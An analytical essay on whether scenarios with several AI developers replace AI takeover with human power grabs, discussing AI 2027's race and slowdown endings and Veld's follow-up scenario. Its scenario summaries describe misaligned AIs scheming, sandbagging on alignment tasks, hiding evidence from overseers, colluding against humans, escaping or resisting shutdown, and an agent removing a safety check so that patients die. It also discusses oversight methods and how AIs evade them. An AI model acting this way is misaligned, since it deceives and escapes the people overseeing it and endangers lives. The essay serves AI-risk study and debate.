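# Human power grabs in place of AI takeover in scenarios with several AI developers

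## From one unopposed AI to several developers

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control of the world against the wishes of the people who built them. In a human power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize control they have no legitimate claim to. AI takeover has received most of the attention, usually in scenarios with a single AI that nobody could oppose. In newer scenarios, several companies and states build AI near the frontier at the same time. Some of these end with humans still in charge, but only very few of them, such as a committee, the head of a company or one government. Whether the additional developers explain this different outcome depends on how much the older argument for AI takeover relied on there being only one developer.

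### The takeover argument and its human counterpart

The best-known form of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The title refers to AI that is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz reconstructs the argument from explicit premises. On his reconstruction, a superintelligent system would be able to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. Its final goals would be largely independent of its abilities (the "orthogonality thesis"). Whatever those goals were, it would probably pursue physical resources, because they help with almost any goal (the "instrumental convergence thesis"). Together, these premises make it likely that such a system would take everything and treat humans as a means to ends that have nothing to do with them.

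*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, by Dung, also depends on politics. Dung argues that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and that if it is possible, incentives and coordination problems mean somebody will. Getting such AI's goals right looks like a hard technical problem. Disempowering humanity would serve many misaligned goals, so Dung concludes that a misaligned AI of this kind would try it. Coordination problems require more than one party, so the presence of several developers is already a reason to expect takeover in this version of the argument.

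"Misaligned" here means that an AI's goals differ from the ones its developers intended. An aligned AI has the goals its developers meant it to have, which leaves open whose orders it follows, and the human version of the threat enters through that opening. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups lay the two side by side in three steps. People develop superhuman AI; the AI is either misaligned and power-seeking or under the control of a small group; it then seizes power, for itself or for the group. They leave unspoken a further premise, that nobody can stop the seizure. With that premise written in, the comparison looks like this:

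| | AI takeover | Human power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI becomes far more capable than humans | The same |
| Goals | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | The AI obeys a small group, and the group seeks power |
| Opposition | Nobody can stop the AI | Nobody can stop the AI and the group behind it |
| Result | The AI takes control | The group takes control |

Only the premise about goals changes in kind. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise observes that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let humans who control AI seize it.

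An AI's motive for seizing power is supposed to come from instrumental convergence, while a human power grab needs people who want to rule and are willing to gamble on it. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 chapter summary, reports that Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use an overwhelming advantage. One reason is that humans are averse to risk, which a commenter there illustrates with the first years of the atomic bomb. The United States would probably have declined even odds of world hegemony or destruction, but an AI without human caution might accept them.

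### The lone AI as a result of the race

The presence of several developers would bear on the premise that the AI is unopposed, and Bostrom allowed for this possibility. In Grace's summary, the question is whether one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and then uses it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. That depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else. Leading projects in the historical examples were ahead by a few months to a few years. If AI progress accelerates, even a rival that started shortly after the leader could be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. The lone AI of the classic story may therefore emerge from a race among many developers.

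Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to the same post, doubted that the gap would open. Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread because an inventor gains more by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the comments, Christiano added that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano found such a leap conceivable but unlikely. The disagreement is about how abruptly capability rises, and knowing the number of developers would not resolve it.

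Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, turn the question of the gap into an inequality in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem: whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future. Their simplest model has two AIs. The second begins its rise to dangerous capability some time after the first (the lag, *LT*). Both take equally long over that rise (*TT*), after which the first needs time to plan and carry out an attack (*AT*) and the second needs time to prepare a defence (*DT*). Counting from the start of the first AI's rise, the attack lands at *TT + AT* and the defence is ready at *LT + TT + DT*. The common term drops out, so the first AI ends up alone whenever

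*AT < LT + DT*.

The defender has to make up its lag as well as prepare. If an attack takes ten days, a defence takes five and the defender lags by six, the attacker wins, even though the attack takes longer than either the defence or the lag alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider an observer who expects a lag of months, an attack within days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. On the probabilities they assign to that outlook, the chance of a single survivor is at least 92%. The model is crude because it assumes that any attack beats an unfinished defence and that the two sides cannot bargain, but it shows how the presence of a second developer can make no difference to the outcome.

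The model also has no term for whose goals the attacker serves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are concerned with autonomous, power-seeking AIs, but an obedient AI with the same head start would be just as sure to win if its owner ordered it to attack. A small lag between developers or a quick defence can prevent anyone from winning, but neither determines whether a winner would be a human or an AI.

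### Companies, states and AIs with different goals

"Several developers" can mean several companies in one country, several states, or several AIs with different goals, and these cases have different consequences.

A government can consolidate the AI companies in its country by merging their projects or their computing power. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American company named Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, with competitors, some of them Chinese, only months behind. The US government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it consolidates all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. A scenario that starts with many developers can therefore end up with a single project in the leading country, because foreign competition leads the government to merge the domestic ones.

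No government has authority over several states to merge them, and some of them have nuclear weapons. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that rivals have a reason to attack first if they merely believe that one effort could take over the world, even before anyone has won. Such an attack would be a different kind of catastrophe, with neither an AI nor a clique in charge.

The number of AIs with different goals can differ from the number of developers. As Grace points out, one company might sell versions of its AI to a range of organisations, each modified for the buyer's purposes, so that the technology would be widespread and much of society would direct it. Conversely, ten companies could each produce a misaligned AI, and those AIs might work together. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) lists what such cooperation would depend on, including whether humans have anything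 to offer an alliance and whether AIs have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people.

If the AIs do stay at odds, humans might benefit. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only one superintelligence, humanity's future depends on that single chance, but in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side, and people could survive as junior members of a coalition, much as small states do. They tentatively prefer the large population, though they concede that humanity could become a casualty of long wars among AIs. Their thought experiment also assumes that each AI's chance is independent of the others', but developers who copy one another's training methods could easily make the same mistakes.

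In *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, Scott Alexander sketches a possible mild version in which enough AIs with different enough values find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy, grow richer than humans, and pursue their goals legally. Humans end up poor and marginal but protected by the same laws, a position Alexander compares to that of Native Americans in the modern United States. This ending has many AIs and no human rulers. Bostrom's book left little room for such outcomes, but *Superintelligence 17*, a later post in the same reading group, cautions against treating that as a consensus and names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal advocate of the view that they are more likely.

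### Grabs, concentration and who loses what

A power grab is an event that may or may not lead to power concentration, a state of affairs in which very few people hold decisive power, whether they seized it or received it lawfully. 80,000 Hours worries about concentration so extreme that a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. It notes that a successful coup would not by itself produce this, because no institution today makes all of those decisions. According to its figures, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as one percent, so whoever took over a government would still have to deal with the rest of the world.

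Power could become concentrated through money, without anyone seizing it. If AI companies paid most of a government's taxes, the government would lose its economic reason to look after citizens whose work no longer mattered, even if elections continued. A company or country with a lasting monopoly on advanced AI could, in principle, keep growing faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. In the Apex story, the executives become strong enough to seize the council but never do, because their AI systems already draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members learn. By 2035, a few executives steer every major decision.

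Bales has terms for what people lose in each case. "Domination" is subjection to illegitimate power, where someone can make you do things you would not otherwise do and has no right to do so. "Incapacitation" is the loss of the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter, company and some meaning. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity's collective loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales devised these terms for AI takeover and mentions seizure by humans only as a separate route to disempowerment, but they also fit human power grabs well.

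A human dictator with an AI army would dominate everyone else. Whether the population was also incapacitated would depend on the dictator's choices, and 80,000 Hours allows that politically powerless people could live in great material comfort if their rulers let them. Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense would not occur, because one person's whims would still shape civilisation. An AI takeover would remove even that influence, including from a company head who had hoped to rule. The humans in Alexander's story would also count as largely disenfranchised, though no single AI governs them.

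Lawful concentration of power is harder to classify. Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that one factor is whether its holders can use it against, or without regard to, the interests of the people under it. By that test, a council with legal authority that nobody can check could dominate a population as thoroughly as a junta.

Humans could also lose influence without any person or AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes AI replacing human labour and thought across the economy, culture and the state, weakening the controls, such as voting and consumer choice, that keep those systems answerable to people. A scenario without a takeover may therefore still end with no human in control.

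### The replacement claim and its rivals

The replacement claim holds that scenarios with several developers end in control by a few humans rather than AI takeover. A reasonable argument points towards it. Bales observes that in a world where no AI has a decisive advantage, humans could ally with some systems against others, which makes force risky for any AI and trade more attractive. If this rules out a rogue AI taking over, the people who own the AI systems are the obvious candidates to do so instead.

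Rival developers would also obstruct a human usurper, because a human power grab and an AI takeover both depend on nobody being able to stop the seizure. For the first to replace the second, the additional developers would have to obstruct AIs more than they obstruct people. Consolidation might make a human power grab the more likely outcome, since a government can order its own companies to merge, but that change would result from having fewer developers.

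One rival account is that having several developers adds the danger of a human power grab without removing the danger of AI takeover. Competition gives each company a reason to skimp on safety, and 80,000 Hours counts this among the main reasons to fear AI takeover. A sole developer would not face that pressure. On this account, having several developers makes takeover more likely, and each developer becomes more reckless because someone else might win total power.

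The other rival account is that the outcome depends on whether alignment succeeds, whatever the number of developers. If alignment fails, the developer that wins the race has built an AI that will not hand over the resulting power. If it succeeds, the winner has an AI that follows orders, and the remaining questions are whose orders it follows and who can resist them. 80,000 Hours notes that people who suspect their AI is misaligned may hesitate to attempt a power grab with it, because it might turn on them. The two rival accounts are compatible, since competition could make alignment less likely to succeed while alignment's success or failure still decided who ended up in control.

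The claim that human power grabs have replaced AI takeover as the danger is an interpretation of the scenarios, and the people who write them do not make it. AI 2027 has a "race" ending and a supposedly good "slowdown" ending. Its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo expects terrible consequences from the default path unless humanity is extremely lucky, and in Rodriguez's account of an interview, he also warns about the slowdown. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but still puts power-seeking AI takeover at the top of its list.

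## The two endings of AI 2027 and who holds power in each

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tell one story up to October 2027 and then give it two endings. In one ending AI takes over the world, and in the other a committee of executives and officials controls the AI. Both endings begin with the same companies, rival country and misaligned system, so comparing them shows which assumptions they changed to keep humans in charge. They wrote the scenario for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI.

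The leading American company in AI 2027 is the fictional OpenBrain, whose domestic competitors are three to nine months behind. China has gathered its best researchers into a collective under a company, DeepCent, which is two months behind OpenBrain in September 2027. By then OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 and ignore the "Spec", OpenBrain's document on how its AIs should behave.

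The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Copies of it do better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them, as though the unaltered system had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, already nervous about misalignment and job losses, also fears that OpenBrain has become too powerful. It expands its contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

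The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the lead over China. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides is enough to change the decision.

### Two misaligned AIs and a treaty

In the race ending, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is good enough at office politics to predict what evidence would alarm the committee and keep any from appearing. When China offers large concessions for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop while they are winning, and the race continues.

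By early 2028, only DeepCent-2, Agent-5's Chinese counterpart, fully understands what Agent-5 is doing. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals. The two AIs agree to support each other against the humans, so the second developer doesn't save humanity, even though its AI is a capable rival with its own reasons to distrust Agent-5. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, the Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing, and both AIs gain factories and armies to run.

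In 2029 America and China end their arms race with a peace treaty. They replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to act for the good of both countries and everyone else. Its goals are actually a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs it replaces, and it has no rival. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

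Having two developers does not prevent AI takeover in the race ending, and it probably contributes to it. Fear of DeepCent is the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running, and the same fear later leads to Agent-5's deployment in the military. The treaty between the two countries then gives the AIs a way to merge that looks legitimate.

Some critics doubt that the AIs would cooperate so readily. *AI 2027 Response*, a forum post on this part of the story, says an AI's values may be so bound up with the rest of its design that nobody could transfer them to a successor. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 might then prefer to fight or to play a kind of Russian roulette. The roulette would presumably still leave one misaligned AI without a rival. A fight is harder to predict and might give people an opening.

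Another objection is that only the AI seems to benefit from the new technology. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points out that cures for cancer and ageing are available by 2029 even in the bad ending. He asks what would happen if both sides had such powers, and doubts that a biological attack would be as decisive as *AI 2027* assumes. This is a fair challenge to the last chapter, but by 2030 the people in the story have handed their defences to the AIs that mean to attack them. For the objection to succeed, some capable AI would have to stay outside the pact and work for humans. The race ending contains no such AI, although several other American companies were only months behind OpenBrain when that ending began.

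### How the slowdown yields an aligned AI

The slowdown starts modestly, with the committee leaving Agent-4 running but locking the shared memory through which half a million copies had been communicating, so the copies have to write to one another in English. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. They isolate copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one about its past research. The copies cannot coordinate a story, so they contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, and was hiding the method so that it could align the next AI to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down as a result.

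Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read. This makes it less capable, so it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training was largely the same, but its overseers would quickly notice any serious plotting. The researchers use it to test many ways of training an AI. They read the resulting models' reasoning to find where their goals depart from the Spec, then try again. By January 2028 this has produced Safer-2, which has the intended goals.

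After that, each AI helps to check the next. Humans can no longer fully follow Safer-3's reasoning, but Safer-2 can, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, by April 2028. People at OpenBrain disagree about whether the AIs are still aligned, since AIs wrote most of the safety tests. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain presses on because DeepCent is close behind, and the gamble succeeds. AI 2027 chose this outcome, and acknowledges in an appendix that this ending rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

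### The merger and the committee's rules

OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent by retraining. To recover it, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The top five trailing American companies effectively close their projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. The leaders of the five companies could have delayed the plan in court, but they accept it in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project, and partly because they are less confident in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is.

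An aligned AI will follow human orders, but the Spec is vague about whose. It seems to put the company's leadership at the top. A few of the people involved begin to fantasise about taking over the world, although they would not put it that way even to themselves. An executive might think it urgent to act before the president makes the AIs personally loyal to the White House, and the president might think that nobody voted for the chief executive. One of them could give the AIs secret loyalties, so that they serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Nobody tries this, some because they have scruples and others because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The AIs' readable reasoning, which exposes their own plots, would also make secret loyalties much harder to hide.

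The Oversight Committee then formalises who is in charge. It now has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the president. Its main rules are these:

- Changes to the Spec need the approval of the full committee.
- The AIs put project leaders' orders above those of other staff, and the committee's formal orders above those of any single leader.
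- The AIs should not assist with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the AIs, except for consumers' data.

The last rule is meant to stop any member from getting a superintelligence's help in plotting against the others. All four rules mainly protect the members from one another, and none gives anyone outside the committee a say. With Safer-3's help, the members discuss whether the Spec should balance everyone's interests equally, who "everyone" is, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself, but they mostly try to avoid answering these questions.

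### An election at home and a coup abroad

The 2028 election is the first real test of the arrangement. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the committee's members support different candidates, and nobody can consult it in secret because the logs are shared. They agree to give both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle. The vice president's opponent argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, which most voters accept, and wins easily.

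Kokotajlo and colleagues call the election only "mostly fair", with reason. In May a smaller version of Safer-4 is released to the public with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. This helps the vice president, who is campaigning on the administration's record of preventing dangerous superintelligence. Equal access for the two campaigns would not cancel out that advantage.

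A treaty with China also raises the vice president's poll numbers, but it conceals a second deal between the two countries' AIs. The Chinese leadership had chosen a quick alignment method that did not work, so DeepCent-2 is misaligned in this ending as well. In July 2028, without its government's knowledge, it tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and is willing to betray it. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their strength. Safer-4 gets most of them, and DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for an extra few percent.

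The public treaty is a decoy that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Under it, both will replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, again called Consensus-1, whose overriding duty is to enforce the treaty. The new chips and AI also secretly enforce the real bargain. Once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House.

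Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup, which the superintelligences had been planning for years, is followed by democratic elections. Similar events take place in other countries, and nations join a federal world government called the United Nations but obviously under American control. Buterin summarizes the scenario's good ending as utopia ["from the US perspective"](*My response to AI 2027*).

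Within the United States, the committee acquired its concentrated power lawfully, by contract and under a statute. Events abroad are closer to a human power grab, because the White House knew that its AI had bargained for the right to overthrow China's government, and nobody in China had consented to that. The elections that follow make this less like a power grab, although they take place in a world that one country runs. Humans also have rather little control by this stage, since Safer-4 made the bargain before reporting it.

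### Who rules the future

The main story leaves the committee with what AI 2027 calls "hard power", while ordinary democratic politics continues around it. In an appendix titled "So who rules the future?", Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this cannot last. AI has become so cheap that people should be able to use it to find out who really runs their country, and they would then demand the power back. The committee could keep them in the dark only by restricting access to honest AI, which Kokotajlo and colleagues would count as subverting democracy. Sooner or later, the committee must either give up its power or use the AIs to keep it.

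Power could spread peacefully if the committee splits. Some members may prefer a world with widely shared power, and they can alert the press or Congress if others plot against democracy. Congress could do little against a united committee backed by every AI. But if the committee is divided, the AIs will not serve only one faction, and members may be reluctant to defend the less democratic side in public. Control could then pass to Congress. A larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, so power might keep spreading until it returned to the public.

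This relies heavily on Congress, which *AI 2027* elsewhere expects to do very little. A note to the web edition explains that Congress and the courts do not intervene early in the story because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. *AI 2027* does not explain why Congress would do better against people who command a superintelligence, beyond the hope that those people will be quarrelling.

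The other route needs only enough ambitious committee members. They could purge or overrule their colleagues, or win them over with smaller concessions. Some might try to keep power out of fear, because a more open government with superintelligent investigators could uncover what they did to gain it. The AI could also offer them the most convenient path to power in history, with very little risk of failure and no need for violence. Their takeover might even look democratic if the AI could keep public opinion in line with the committee's wishes. The committee could then probably hold power indefinitely.

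AI 2027 calls both continuations of its slowdown ending plausible and does not put odds on either. It does say that the struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, since Safer-4 could already foresee it, and that by 2030 the committee members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if outsiders did not. Rodriguez and Cox therefore go further than AI 2027 when they summarize its alternative to extinction as an "irreversible concentration of power", because that is only one of the two continuations.

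Under the committee in AI 2027, poverty disappears, many diseases become curable, and people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones that answers honestly except on certain topics. Some would call the surveillance system dystopian, though it mostly targets real crime. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the long-run outcome to be very positive for most people, compared with what those people expected in 2025. In Bales's terms, people might live under domination without incapacitation.

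AI 2027 does not recommend its slowdown ending. It endorses the decision to slow down, but describes the rest as a best guess at how humanity might muddle through, with luck and with "virtuous people winning power struggles". In July 2026 the same group published a plan it does endorse, AI 2040: Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a call for a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

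### Would Agent-4 go quietly?

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) finds the race ending realistic but the slowdown ending full of "wildly optimistic miracles". MIRI, which published the piece, has long warned of AI takeover, but Harms writes in a personal capacity. The first miracle is that Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down. An AI that capable would foresee the danger, in part because it would have read AI 2027. Harms expects it to escape its data centres as a precaution and to prepare countermeasures that would take effect if anyone tried to stop it. Other countries might gladly host it in exchange for its help.

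A reply in the discussion under *Thoughts on AI 2027* defends Agent-4's caution. It argues that OpenBrain would crack down much harder on an escape attempt than on lying about research, and that an escaped copy would lack the computing power to keep up with other AIs. Kokotajlo has accepted the criticism of this caution as a good one. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at politics, or that the committee might lock the shared memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision. But he agreed that Agent-4 had plausible ways to resist, such as planting a back door or letting a competitor steal a copy of it. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts from the premise that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight".

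This concession matters more than most objections to the plot, because everything the committee later controls depends on that shutdown. AI 2027 had already said that Agent-4's scheming could very plausibly have gone undetected. Harms also has doubts about Agent-4's replacement, because developers who keep selecting hard for AIs that seem safe may end up with AIs that are merely good at seeming safe.

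Harms also objects on political grounds, saying that the calm election "smells like hopium". Harms takes the president to be Donald Trump and expects him to attempt a third term. In Harms's view, either the resulting conflict would wreck the committee's cooperation, or the president would have the AIs secure his re-election. Harms cannot see what would hold such a tense political order together. If that is right, the human power grab that the appendix treats as one possibility might come during the 2028 campaign, before most people knew that such power existed.

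Harms also objects to the scenario's single front-runner. Harms expects several American companies to stay within about two months of one another, because researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal them. One AI 2027 author replied that the race looked closer than it had six months before, but that a lead of a couple of months for one company was still a reasonable guess. AI 2027 includes many developers, but only OpenBrain and DeepCent affect the outcome after the first chapters, so the scenario is a weak test of what would happen with many competing developers.

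### What differs between the branches

In a footnote to the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow the term "Conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined Conditioners who could "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". Kokotajlo and colleagues apply the term to Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and to the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending. The Committee holds much the same position of power as the AIs do in the race ending.

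| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects in 2028 | OpenBrain and DeepCent | OpenBrain and DeepCent |
| American AI | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Trailing American companies | No merger | Merger into OpenBrain |
| Bargain between the AIs | Joint successor with no loyalty to humans | Joint successor that enforces a deal in America's favour |
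| Who ends up in control | Consensus-1 | The committee, or those to whom it yields power |

Both endings have the same number of leading projects and use the same device to settle their rivalry. In the slowdown ending, however, the American AI is aligned and the American companies have merged. China centralises its AI effort in both endings and never solves alignment, which helps separate the effects of these two changes. Its leaders lose power along with everyone else in the race ending, and lose it in the slowdown ending to a coup that their own AI helped arrange. Within the story, then, consolidation without alignment does not keep a country's rulers in control.

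Consolidation also gives OpenBrain enough computing power to use a slower, safer AI while DeepCent is catching up. Without consolidation, competition might have kept OpenBrain from aligning its AI. Consolidation also places the only aligned superintelligence under a committee of at most twenty people. Power might have been spread more widely if six American companies had each built an aligned AI, but neither ending covers that case.

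AI 2027 also sets the outcome of its slowdown ending in advance. The race ending came from repeatedly asking what would happen next, while the slowdown ending came from looking for the most likely path from the same starting point to a world in which humans stay in control. The notes to the web edition describe the slowdown ending as the harder one to write. Alignment and a merger are therefore AI 2027's estimate of what keeping humans in control would require.

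## Scenarios that change the number of rivals or the holder of power

AI 2027 leaves open what would happen if OpenBrain had close American rivals, or if one person, rather than a committee, ended up controlling its AI. Steven Veld and Alex Kastner each wrote a later scenario that addresses these questions. Both scenarios keep AI 2027's leading company, dates and pace of progress, so they come closer to a controlled comparison than most stories about the future.

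### Two rivals one month behind

Veld wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* for the AI Futures Project at the start of 2026, when several American companies seemed to be competing for the lead. In the story, two fictional companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 a month behind OpenBrain, while China's DeepCent is more than six months behind. The other deliberate change is that Agent-4, OpenBrain's misaligned AI, fights back when people try to shut it down.

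The closer race first affects products. All three companies need revenue and investors to pay for chips and power, so they sell powerful agents before their engineers have fixed the faults. A hospital network has a NeuroMorph agent update its medication software. To make the program faster, the agent removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers discover that the agent knew of the danger and did not report it. Protests break out in several states. Congress requires AI companies to submit their models for national-security testing and puts $1.5 billion into research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain stays at 3%.

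Elaris, which competes on its reputation for reliability, keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text longer than its rivals do and falls behind as a result. It switches to a faster, more opaque method only after NeuroMorph's research on detecting deception gives it some way to check the results. Its next model, Elara-3, is aligned.

When a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4, the American government has a second AI to turn to, unlike in AI 2027. This is Elara-3, which comes from a different company and is roughly as capable. The president orders the two AIs to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developers. Agent-4, which is cleverer and less scrupulous, casts enough doubt on Elara-3 that human experts cannot be sure which to believe. The White House decides it cannot keep running an AI that is more likely than not misaligned, and orders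 OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

Two mergers then reduce the three American companies to one. NeuroMorph joins Elaris voluntarily after the leak, and its shareholders get 40% of the combined company. A few weeks later, American intelligence learns that China has pulled ahead, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The White House also sets up an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders, much like the one in AI 2027. In AI 2027 everything goes to OpenBrain because it is ahead, but here the government has a choice and picks the company whose AI looks more trustworthy.

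Agent-4 survives its shutdown. It has already let Chinese spies steal a copy and has allied itself with DeepCent's AI, Deep-2, which is also misaligned. It spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. The United States responds by offering 15% of its AI computing power to countries that submit to inspections, and gives its closest allies seats with limited votes on the Oversight Committee. In December 2027 Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they decide to bargain.

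Deep-2 and Agent-4, the two misaligned AIs, propose leaving the Earth to Elara-3 and dividing the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The misaligned AIs get three quarters of space even though they would probably lose an all-out conflict. Elara-3's bargaining position is weaker because it cares about the people who would die in one and shares humans' dislike of gambling everything.

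A new AI, again called Consensus-1, enforces both a public arms-control treaty and the division of space, which only top American officials know about. For several months, the treaty requires countries to switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, and countries join a world government led by the United States.

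This outcome only partly fits either heading. AI systems that nobody wanted end up with most of the universe, but humans still govern the Earth, under the leadership of one state. The overthrow of foreign governments with an AI's help looks like a human power grab by that state, as in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

### Racing, deployment and variety

Veld identifies three main effects of a close race. The most familiar is that each company becomes more reluctant to slow down and spends less on alignment, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Veld gave this little weight in the plot because OpenBrain spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in AI 2027 anyway. His scenario therefore barely tests the main reason to think that competition leads to AI takeover.

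Veld thinks earlier deployment probably reduces both the danger of losing control of AI and the danger of concentrated power. Companies that compete for customers release powerful models sooner, so the public and the government find out what AI can do and scrutinise its developers more closely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, made a related point in *50* (2026), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. OpenBrain's internal AI is often at least a few months ahead of anything outsiders can see, and Lifland thinks a closer race would probably shrink that gap, though it could also make the racing worse.

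The benefit depends on the public paying attention. A commenter on Veld's scenario thought that four deaths in a hospital would make the news for a day, and guessed that the shift in the story would take about 10,000 deaths. Even then, the commenter expected a badly designed policy.

The third effect is variety, and Veld is unsure whether it helps. More developers make it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment and also that at least one fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each company independently has a 50% chance of success. With one company, an aligned AI and a misaligned one are equally likely. With three, the chance of at least one aligned AI is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI is the same. If both kinds exist, the outcome depends on which prevails.

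Veld lists advantages on each side. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself, and humans who recognise that it is aligned will support it. A misaligned AI can act without asking permission or obeying the law, and can exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence, perhaps including biological weapons. In the story, American computing power eventually lets Elara-3 overtake its opponents, but Veld says the opponents would have taken over if they had had more time.

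Veld was surprised to finish so close to AI 2027's slowdown ending, since the middle of his story departs so far from AI 2027. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, and both ran into problems. One explanation is that parties who cannot trust each other need a powerful enforcer to hold them to a deal. But Veld took Consensus-1 from AI 2027, and he says he does not know whether the resemblance reflects reality or his own lack of imagination.

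Some of the resemblance comes from Veld's choices. According to a note to the scenario, the deal could plausibly have collapsed, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have attempted a takeover and a world war would have followed. Veld chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. He also says that Elaris succeeds at alignment partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. A different choice on either point could have led to AI takeover with the same set of companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the rush of events followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggested that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything.

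### A company head without a close rival

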